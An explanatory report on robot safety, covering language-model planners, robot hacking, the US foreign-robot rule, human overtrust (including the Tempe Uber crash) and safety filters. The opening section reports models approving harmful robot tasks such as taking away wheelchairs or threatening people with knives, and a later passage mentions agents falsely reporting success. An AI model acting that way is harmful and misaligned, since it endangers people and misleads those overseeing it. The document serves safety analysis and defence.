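An intruder who can send requests to a robot may not need to change the robot to misuse it. Its owner, or someone who lives with them, can already send it requests. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested how language models meant to control robots respond to harmful tasks, some based on FBI reports of stalking and other abuse through technology.

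*Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (The Robot Report, 2025) reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutches or cane. Several rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife or to photograph someone in a shower without consent. One proposed that the robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

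Calling a task "feasible" is a weaker claim than calling it "acceptable", because a task can be possible but wrong. The reported results are also written judgements from models released no later than 2025, not robot actions. Even so, a planner asked only whether a robot can do something may give a dangerous answer.

Authentication doesn't solve this problem, because an abusive partner may have a valid account. The researchers want independent safety certification, like that for aircraft or medicines, and say a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that AI-enabled robots need layered safeguards that take context into account, because people can trick the robots into unsafe actions.

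Safety checks need to account for context because the same movement can be helpful or harmful. Moving an empty wheelchair out of a doorway is reasonable unless its owner is sitting nearby and can't walk, and a list of forbidden words would miss that difference. Using several layers of checks also helps. If the planner misreads the situation, separate checks on the plan and the movement could still catch the mistake.

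### Attacks known to have happened

In May 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes and shouted racist abuse through at least one of them, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that October. Ecovacs attributed one break-in to login details stolen from another service, so a unique password might have prevented it.

The other evidence is weaker. As of 30 September 2025, CISA had recorded only a proof of concept for that year's Unitree flaw. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, and both *MuTRAP* and the SmolVLA study are laboratory experiments. None of these cases involved a known injury. However, the public record probably misses some attacks, because owners may not notice surveillance and companies may not announce intrusions they find.

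A database of published weaknesses gives a better idea of the opportunities for attack. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026. Of its 255 entries on robots themselves, 167 describe weaknesses that could be exploited over a network with no login and no action by the user. About half (127) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. By the group's own assessment, 81 could have serious physical effects. As with Unitree, the counts partly reflect which products researchers can afford to examine.

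### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it may no longer authorise for sale. The day before, a group of government agencies convened by the White House had determined that these robots pose an unacceptable risk (FCC, 2026). A 2019 law then required the commission to list them.

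The agencies' reasons were that dependence on foreign robots creates a weakness in the supply chain and that networked robots create a cybersecurity risk. They said hostile actors could use the robots to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer" them. The notice and its fact sheet describe these as possibilities and cite no actual attack.

The action applies only to new models, according to the fact sheet, FCC (2026), so it is narrower than the import ban that news reports often described. People can keep the robots they own, and shops can go on importing and selling models that already have approval. The action does not affect federal agencies' purchases. A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption.

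The rule covers every foreign country, though the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that it is widely understood to target China. "Foreign-produced" means anything that fails the US government's "Buy American" test (Thompson Hine, 2026), so a robot could count as foreign-produced because too many of its parts come from abroad.

*US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026) criticizes the definition as broad enough to include robot vacuums. Including them makes some sense for security, given what the Shark and DJI flaws exposed. China replied that its technology benefits the world and is not a threat, according to *FCC Bans Import of Chinese-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China's Dominance in Market* (2026). The same article reports that the rule may protect US companies from cheaper competitors but is unlikely to slow China's robot industry.

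A more basic problem is that the rule classifies robots by where they were made rather than how secure they are. It may reduce the risk that a foreign government will pressure a manufacturer for access, but it does not fix the Unitree robots already in use or require tests of American ones, such as the Vision 60 made by Philadelphia-based Ghost Robotics. Morrison Foerster notes that a new variant of an approved robot needs a new authorisation. A foreign maker that redesigned a robot's hardware to remove a flaw might therefore be unable to sell the safer version without an exemption, while the old one stayed on sale.

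### Limits that an intruder cannot change

An intruder who controls the robot's main computer can change any speed limit stored there. A stronger design puts limits on force and speed in a separate motor controller, where neither the main computer nor the network can change them. The motors will then stay within those limits even if the policy, a false command or a tampered plan specifies a faster movement.

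Speed matters a great deal because the energy of a moving arm is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 .$$

An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. People also have more time to move away from the slower arm.

Such limits have to be low enough to protect people but still let the robot work. A robot that lifts heavy boxes needs a lot of force, and an intruder can use as much as the limit allows. A speed limit doesn't stop a slow-moving knife from cutting someone, or an intruder from watching through the robot's camera in a bedroom. An emergency stop needs the same independence. A physical button that cuts the motors' power works even when an intruder has locked the operator out, provided that cutting the power doesn't make the robot fall on someone.

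## Why do people trust robots too much?

People overtrust a robot when they rely on it more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust it when they rely on it less than that. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes both as a mismatch between a person's trust and the robot's trustworthiness.

Suppose a household robot carries plates safely on 999 of 1,000 trips, but hot pans on only 950. Someone who leaves it alone with both trusts it too much with pans, and someone who watches it carry every plate probably trusts it too little with plates. To measure overtrust, researchers therefore have to compare how much people rely on a robot for a particular task with how reliably it does that task. A questionnaire about how much people trust robots in general can't provide that comparison.

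Trusting robots too little can also be dangerous. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), the roboticist Alan Wagner notes that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot could save lives by leading people out safely, but only if they followed it.

### Why attention fades

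The less often an automated system fails, the worse people are at detecting its failures, according to research reviewed in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found "automation complacency", which means monitoring an automated system too little, in simulated industrial work, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People probably check less because, after hundreds of uneventful runs, checking has never made a difference.

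Expectations also affect what people notice when they do look. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two laboratory studies that used short clips of driving scenes. When half the scenes contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second of video to detect hazards with 80% accuracy. When only 1% of scenes contained one, people given a brief view missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

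A supervisor's fading attention can cancel much of the benefit of a better robot. Suppose a robot fails in 1 run in 100 and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, so 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. A new version fails in 1 run in 1,000, but the supervisor now pays less attention and misses 57% of the failures. About 1 run in 1,750 then goes wrong unnoticed, so a 90% drop in failures has reduced unnoticed failures by only 43%.

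### Why people accept a machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Checking takes effort, and when the machine is usually right, skipping the check usually does no harm. People can then skip it out of habit when the machine is wrong. According to Wagner, people in emergencies are also often tense and confused, and react to a robot without considering how well it has performed.

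Fluent speech may make this worse. A person who is unsure often hesitates, but a language model can sound equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, as with the false reports of success in the *LEAF* tests. A humanlike body could also mislead people, because they tend to interpret a robot's movements as they would a person's. If a humanoid turns its head towards a child, a parent may assume that it has detected the child, even if the movement is unrelated to what the policy detects.

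There is still little direct evidence on robots that use language models. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared such a robot with a scripted one. Both gave people spoken instructions and pointed to objects. Perceived confidence averaged 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. No other usability rating differed significantly, and some participants criticised the language model's answers as inappropriate.

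This result is suggestive at best. Its p-value was 0.039, and the experiment compared several measures. With ten independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. The experiment also measured people's impressions, not whether they followed wrong instructions. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that language models often increase overtrust in robots, and links this to the models' opacity, hallucinations and inconsistent reasoning. That is plausible, but a convincing test would measure how often people follow the robot when it is right and when it is wrong.

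### The 2016 evacuation experiment

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. Each participant first followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot navigated badly on the way. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier.

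If 13 people saw the robot navigate badly and all 13 followed it, the researchers can be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar people would do the same in the same setting. The sample is large enough to show that following was common. It is less clear that following was a mistake, because a robot that takes a roundabout route to a meeting room might still be able to guide people to an exit.

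Further trials tested more obvious failures. According to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*, the research involved 42 volunteers, most of them students, and some people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, which is much clearer evidence of overtrust.

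The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. People in a real fire might still follow a robot out of politeness, but not to complete a study.

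Other experiments have given very different results. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, wrote in 2021 that only one evacuation experiment outside his team's research had tested a physical robot with human subjects, and that robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

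In a talk titled *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) again concluded that people tend to overtrust robots in stressful evacuations. He based that conclusion on his own team's work, so it is not an independent replication. The evidence shows that people can follow an unreliable robot in an emergency, but not how often they would in a real one.

### The Tempe collision

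On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Time before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards a phone |
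| 5.6 s | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for a second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Control passes to the operator | Starts to steer |

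The car hit her at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path correctly. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator had spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. One such look, earlier that evening on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber's test fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times, so operators had driven it many times without a problem.

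The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's software held back hard braking for one second in an emergency, and it did not alert the operator when that second began. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not use it to reduce the impact. These choices made the operator's attention the main protection against an error that Uber could have foreseen.

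### Is there enough time to take over?

A supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and act, and then the machine needs time to stop. For a car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $a$, with a hazard at distance $D$, the supervisor can prevent contact if

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{act}}\le \frac{D}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}.$$

In Tempe, the car came out of a curve about 74 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 20 metres a second. It could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. The supervisor therefore had

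$$\frac{74}{20}-\frac{20}{2\times 9}\approx 2.6\ \text{seconds}.$$

The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds. It seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed.

In a simulator study cited in the NTSB's 2026 report, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after glancing away from the road for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds after glancing away for more than 1.6 seconds. An attentive operator who needed 1.5 seconds could have stopped in time by either calculation. An operator who had just begun a two-second glance at a screen would have needed about 4 seconds to respond, which is too long.

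When the Tempe operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the woman and needed about 20 metres to stop, so even instant braking could not have prevented contact. Household robots move more slowly, but people are often much closer to them. An arm moving at half a metre a second reaches a hand 40 centimetres away in 0.8 seconds, so someone who needs 1.5 seconds to respond can't prevent contact even if they are watching.

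### Hands-free driving

The NTSB's 2026 report examines two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car that had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver had been looking at a screen for directions to a charging station.

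A camera monitoring the driver's gaze had already triggered two warnings in the last 30 seconds. In the final five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4 seconds or less each time. These glances were too short for the driver to recognise the hazard, but each one reset the timer for the next warning. The NTSB attributed the inattention to overreliance, even though it found that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do.

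The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence of overtrust. The driver was impaired, was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and was probably using a phone. The NTSB's report says overreliance was likely one of several factors that may have interacted. Its news release, NTSB (2026), says more firmly that overreliance contributed to both crashes.

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires an attentive driver despite its name. In March 2026 it advanced one inquiry to a later stage and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The inquiry will assess whether FSD detects when poor visibility degrades its performance and warns the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA has also warned Tesla that one function could encourage drowsy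 drivers to turn FSD on and lead drivers to rely too much on FSD.

A crash in a car with driver assistance doesn't by itself show that the driver trusted the system too much. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

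### How many robots can one person supervise?

How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on whether the robots can wait safely for help. One person may be able to look after many robots that can stop safely and ask for help, but can't reliably supervise even one that can hurt someone within a second or two of making a mistake.

Suppose a robot works alone for a time $N$ and then needs a person for a time $I$. One person can supervise at most

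$$\frac{N}{I}+1$$

such robots. If each robot works alone for 9.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the limit is 20. If the supervisor also needs 30 seconds to understand each new situation, $I$ doubles to a minute and the limit falls to about 10.

Even these limits hold only if the robots never need help at the same time. If each of 20 robots independently needs help 5% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With five robots, this happens about 2% of the time. Robots affected by the same problem, such as a power cut, will need help together more often, as the remote-assistance queues in San Francisco showed.

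### Attention monitors and warnings

Attention monitoring works better if it measures total time looking away, not just the length of each glance. The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. BlueCruise's timer kept restarting, but a limit of 10 seconds in any 30 would have caught the driver's inattention. For its top ratings, the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP already requires monitors to detect repeated glances away.

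But gaze is only a rough measure of attention. In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking ahead for the final five seconds, but an image from the car showed the driver holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, in the line of sight to the road. A driver can also look at the road while thinking about something else.

Displaying the software's uncertainty could show a supervisor when to pay close attention. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the woman for several seconds, a sign that something was wrong. A warning at the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact, might have given the operator time to brake. However, software often changes its classification of harmless objects too, so many of these warnings could be false. The display would also be unreliable if the software's confidence estimates were inaccurate.

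### Training and explanations

Uber had trained its operators to expect hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians, and the NTSB found that lack of experience or knowledge played no part in the crash. One-time training before the job starts can't counter months of uneventful driving. Occasional simulated failures on the job might help more, because people detect hazards better when they see them often. These simulations have to be safe, realistic, and timed so that supervisors can't predict them.

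After the crash, Uber put two operators in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that raised an alert when an operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but didn't measure how much they improved attention.

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* recommends that robots explain their behaviour concisely, and suggests using language models to produce the explanations. An explanation helps most when the person can check it. If a robot says "I am turning left because the corridor on the right is blocked", the person can look to the right, whereas "I have found the safest route" gives them nothing specific to check. A fluent but false explanation could increase overtrust, and the agents in *LEAF* often misdiagnosed their own failures.

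### Designs that need no rapid rescue

It is safer to design the robot so that nobody has to step in within seconds. The Tempe car already had a suitable system, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. When the British testing group Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Uber later changed the frequency of its own radar so that the Volvo's braking could stay on.

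Automatic braking has limits too. The NTSB found that both BlueCruise crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle, because the cars approached stationary vehicles at high speed in the dark. Driving more slowly would have helped the automatic systems as well as the drivers. In Philadelphia, if no other vehicle had blocked the view, the stopped car would have been visible for about 5 seconds at the Ford's actual speed and 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

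### When people learn appropriate trust

People can learn when to rely on a machine. In the simulations that preceded the 2016 experiment, they stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. Even in the staged fire, some people stopped following the robot once it made obvious errors during the emergency. Someone who uses a household robot every day might quickly learn that it handles plates well but pans badly.

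People can learn this way only if failures are frequent enough and they find out about each one soon afterwards. If a robot fails once in 1,000 tasks and does ten tasks a day, its owner will wait 100 days on average for a failure, and may never see a serious one. The owner will notice a dropped plate at once, but may think the robot has done its job when it has left a door unlocked.

Experience with a robot is also a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. Someone who has watched a robot work safely in an empty kitchen has learned little about how it behaves around a toddler. A software update can make experience with the old version misleading, so owners need to know what has changed and be able to watch the new version on low-risk tasks before relying on it again.

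## What can protect people when the learned controller is wrong?

Better training can make a learned controller fail less often, but nobody can list every situation in which it will still fail. Engineers can therefore add a simpler, independent layer that overrides the controller when it is about to do something dangerous. In the Tempe collision, Volvo's emergency braking could have been such a layer if Uber had not switched it off.

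This layer can be simple because its job is narrow. A robot clearing a table has to recognise plates and plan how to grasp them, but to avoid hitting someone it may only need to detect that something is half a metre away and brake. Engineers can test a short braking rule thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works, which they can't do for a policy with billions of parameters.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues that a robot should not rely on a chatbot's logic to decide whether it can safely swing a heavy arm near someone's face. He wants zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These measures fit Robey and colleagues' argument for layered safeguards.

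The safety layer also has to differ from the controller in its method, its sensors or both, because learned components often share faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

### The Simplex design

Engineers first used the Simplex design to try out new controllers on dangerous machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

1. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, does the work but comes with no guarantee of safety.
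2. A simple, trusted controller can bring the machine out of danger.
3. A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

The learned controller can be as complex as needed, because the design only limits when it may act. But the monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to succeed. If the backup needs 45 centimetres to stop an arm and the monitor switches when a hand is 30 centimetres away, the arm will hit the hand even though the backup works as designed.

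Engineers therefore have to work out the set of states from which the backup is certain to succeed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this set limits how freely the learned controller can work. If engineers can prove safety only for slow movements, the monitor will interrupt fast ones that would have been safe. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the set by recalculating it for the current conditions and choosing among several backups. In their path-following tests, the design kept the system safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

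The monitor in a Simplex design usually checks whether the backup controller can still prevent harm, while many runtime monitors for learned policies estimate whether the robot will complete its task.

### Stopping distance and separation

If a robot moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at rate $a$, it travels

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, travels $0.20+0.25=0.45$ metres before it stops. At half the speed, it travels about 0.16 metres.

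The person may be moving too. The robot in this example takes 0.7 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 0.45 metres, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. The robot therefore has to start reacting when they are at least 1.57 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. If the robot moves at half the speed, 0.88 metres plus the margin is enough.

Speed-and-separation monitoring applies this calculation continuously. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down as that distance shrinks and stops if it becomes too small. Like the separate motor limits that protect against an intruder, this rule works regardless of why the robot is moving, as long as the sensors and brakes don't depend on the controller.

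It is a poor fit for jobs that involve contact. A robot can't hand someone a cup from 1.57 metres away.

### Limits on force

When people work close to a robot, designers can instead limit how hard it can press or hit them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets such limits for contact between people and industrial robots. It allows a brief impact to be up to twice as forceful as sustained pressure, such as an arm pinning a hand against a table.

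Policies often break safety limits, including limits on force, while doing their tasks. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rechecked simulated runs for problems such as excessive force, disturbed objects and tilted cups. They set the contact force limit at 200 newtons, loosely based on ISO/TS 15066. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their LIBERO tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs did. The simulations included no people, and many of the violations were minor, such as pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres.

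When a LIBERO run exceeded a force limit, it typically did so for a single control step, with little warning. Software that reacts only after the measured force rises will therefore usually be too late. The robot has to be moving slowly before contact, or its motors have to be too weak to exceed the limit.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each movement just before the robot makes it and changes it only if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which measures how much safety margin remains when the robot is in state $x$. For example, $h$ could be the distance between the gripper and a vase. The robot is safe while $h(x)\ge 0$, and the filter enforces

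$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the command to the robot, $\dot h$ is how fast the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robot may approach the limit, but it must do so more slowly as it gets closer, and it may not go past the limit.

Suppose $\alpha(h)=2h$. With half a metre of margin, the gripper may approach the vase at up to 1 metre per second. With 10 centimetres, it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and with no margin it may only stay still, move sideways or back away. Following this rule from 1 metre per second requires braking at 2 metres per second squared, so a robot with weaker brakes would need a more cautious $\alpha$. A real filter also has to allow for its reaction time.

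Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's choice:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

If the policy's command is already safe, the filter doesn't change it. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

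### A filter for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called AEGIS that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and a detector finds it in the camera image. The software then uses depth measurements to fit an egg-shaped boundary around the object and another around the gripper, and the filter keeps the two apart. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

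Hu and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles added to LIBERO tasks. With the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 68.9% of runs, up from 17.1% without it. Its success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles that then got in its way. But on the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

The AEGIS filter comes with a mathematical proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet almost a third of the runs had a collision. The proof assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and that the boundary fully encloses it, but the software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit things. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends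 AEGIS to more of the arm and to moving hazards, which matters around people.

### The price in task success

A filter can push the robot into positions that were not in its training data. Hu and colleagues saw this when a robot arm rose over an obstacle and then failed to return to its task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a real arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. They compared a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations with two trained on the same number of more varied ones. In the first varied set, people did the task along curved or offset paths with no obstacle. In the second, they steered around obstacles in several directions. The table shows how often the robot finished without a collision, with 20 runs per cell.

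| Model and task | Ordinary training, no filter | Ordinary training, filter | Varied paths, filter | Paths around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies with ordinary training hit the obstacle in every run, though they completed the task in 30% to 70% of runs. With the filter, none of the 240 runs in the table had a collision. But the completion rate of π0.5 with ordinary training fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. A robot that fails this often is not much use, and its owner might switch the filter off.

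Varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, but the controller still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues removed it, π0.5 trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones. The tests used fixed obstacles, so they don't show how well the filter would protect a moving hand.

### Training safety into the policy

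The alternative is to teach the policy to act safely in the first place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this by letting a simulated robot practise and charging it a cost for unsafe behaviour. They looked for the policy that maximises task reward $J(\theta)$ while keeping the average safety cost $C(\theta)$ within a budget $b$:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le b .$$

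During training, the penalty for each violation rose while violations exceeded the allowed limit and fell when they were within it. Violations included colliding with things in view, hitting objects the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile things near its target, knocking down something balanced on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

The table compares the result with FLaRe, a method that trains a policy by practice for task success alone.

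| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost per run, FLaRe | Safety cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total safety cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and success rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues' policy also failed more safely than FLaRe. When they made the tasks practically impossible, its average safety cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

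But the cost did not reach zero. Zhang and colleagues allowed some violations by setting the budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost. In the hardest task, the robot still incurred about eight units of cost per run, which rose to 12.5 when colours, lighting and materials all changed. They also ran a trained policy on a real robot, but the evidence from it is mostly demonstration videos.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA on average, with higher task success. It trains the policy to pursue the task only where it can still stay safe, and to focus on recovery when it is near danger. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. This raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8% and lowered task success slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

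### Filter or training?

The best argument for filters is that they don't depend on the policy having learned to act safely. A trained policy is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and in Huang and colleagues' tests it also became less safe there, while the filter kept working. Engineers can read a filter's rule, test it separately and keep it unchanged when they update the policy. Safety training only makes violations less likely, so a robot with an average cost of 0.4 per run could still hurt someone in its way.

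The best argument for training a policy to be safe is that a filter acts too late to make good plans. A filter can keep a knife from touching a child, but it won't plan a path around the other side of the table. *SafeDojo* (2026) similarly argues that corrections at run time don't teach the policy to avoid future dangers. Through training, a policy can also learn about hazards that are hard to express as a distance, such as a glass balanced on an edge. If it seldom needs correcting, it also avoids most of the loss in task success that corrections cause.

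The real-arm results support using both training and a filter. Training can make the robot competent and usually careful, and a filter can enforce the few limits that engineers can state precisely. A filter alone would protect people from being hit better than training alone, as long as the robot can reliably detect where they are.

### What a filter cannot judge

AEGIS depends on learned models to choose and locate the obstacle. If these models use the same camera as the policy, glare can cause errors in both, and the filter will then steer the robot around a spot where there is no obstacle. A laser scanner that stops the robot when anything comes too close is cruder but more independent of the policy.

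Harm that depends on context is harder to filter out. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter that only keeps the kettle from touching things would allow both. Engineers could add a rule against pouring when a hand is within 30 centimetres of the spout, but this would also stop the robot from filling a mug that someone is holding. The filter would have to interpret the scene nearly as well as the policy does to tell these cases apart, so it would no longer be simple.

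Some researchers are trying to build filters that take safety rules in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls the approach promising, but when its filters worked from camera images, collisions still happened in 46% to 72% of runs on two tasks. For now, crude rules are more reliable for the worst hazards, even though they will make the robot refuse some harmless requests.

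### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

An emergency stop on a factory arm can cut the power and let brakes hold the arm still. A walking humanoid uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone. Its safe state is standing still and balancing, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem with a Unitree G1 in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, detected anyone who entered and sent a stop command over a wireless link. This took about a tenth of a second. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced stop, so the whole process took up to about 1.1 seconds.

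At 1.6 metres per second, a person walks about 1.8 metres in that time. The curtain would have to stand at least that far from anything the robot could hit, which is more than the width of the work area. It would have to be even further away if the robot might be walking towards the person.

Stopping faster isn't always safer, because a sudden halt can topple the robot. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down first. Ding and colleagues cut the wireless connection in 12 trials, and the robot stopped without falling every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. Every part of the system up to the robot itself can use certified components, but the complete stop can't be certified because nobody has established how often the G1's balancing software fails.

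Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current position. If the chance of success becomes too low, the monitor can stop the robot before it gets into a worse position. On five new runs of a real G1, it identified 94.1% of the moments when a stop would have been unsafe, but also flagged 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, most of the unsafe stops were unsafe because the robot's upper body hit something as it moved into its standing pose, so an emergency stop can be dangerous even if the robot keeps its balance.

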